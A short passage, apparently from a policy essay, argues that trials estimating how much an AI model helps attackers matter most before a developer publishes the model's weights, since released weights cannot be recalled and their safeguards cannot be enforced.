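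A better estimate of AI uplift is likely to be most useful before a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if a later trial shows that the model gives attackers substantial help. Waiting for the trial delays the benefits of open weights to researchers and to organisations that want to run their own systems, but the developer can still publish if the trial shows little uplift.
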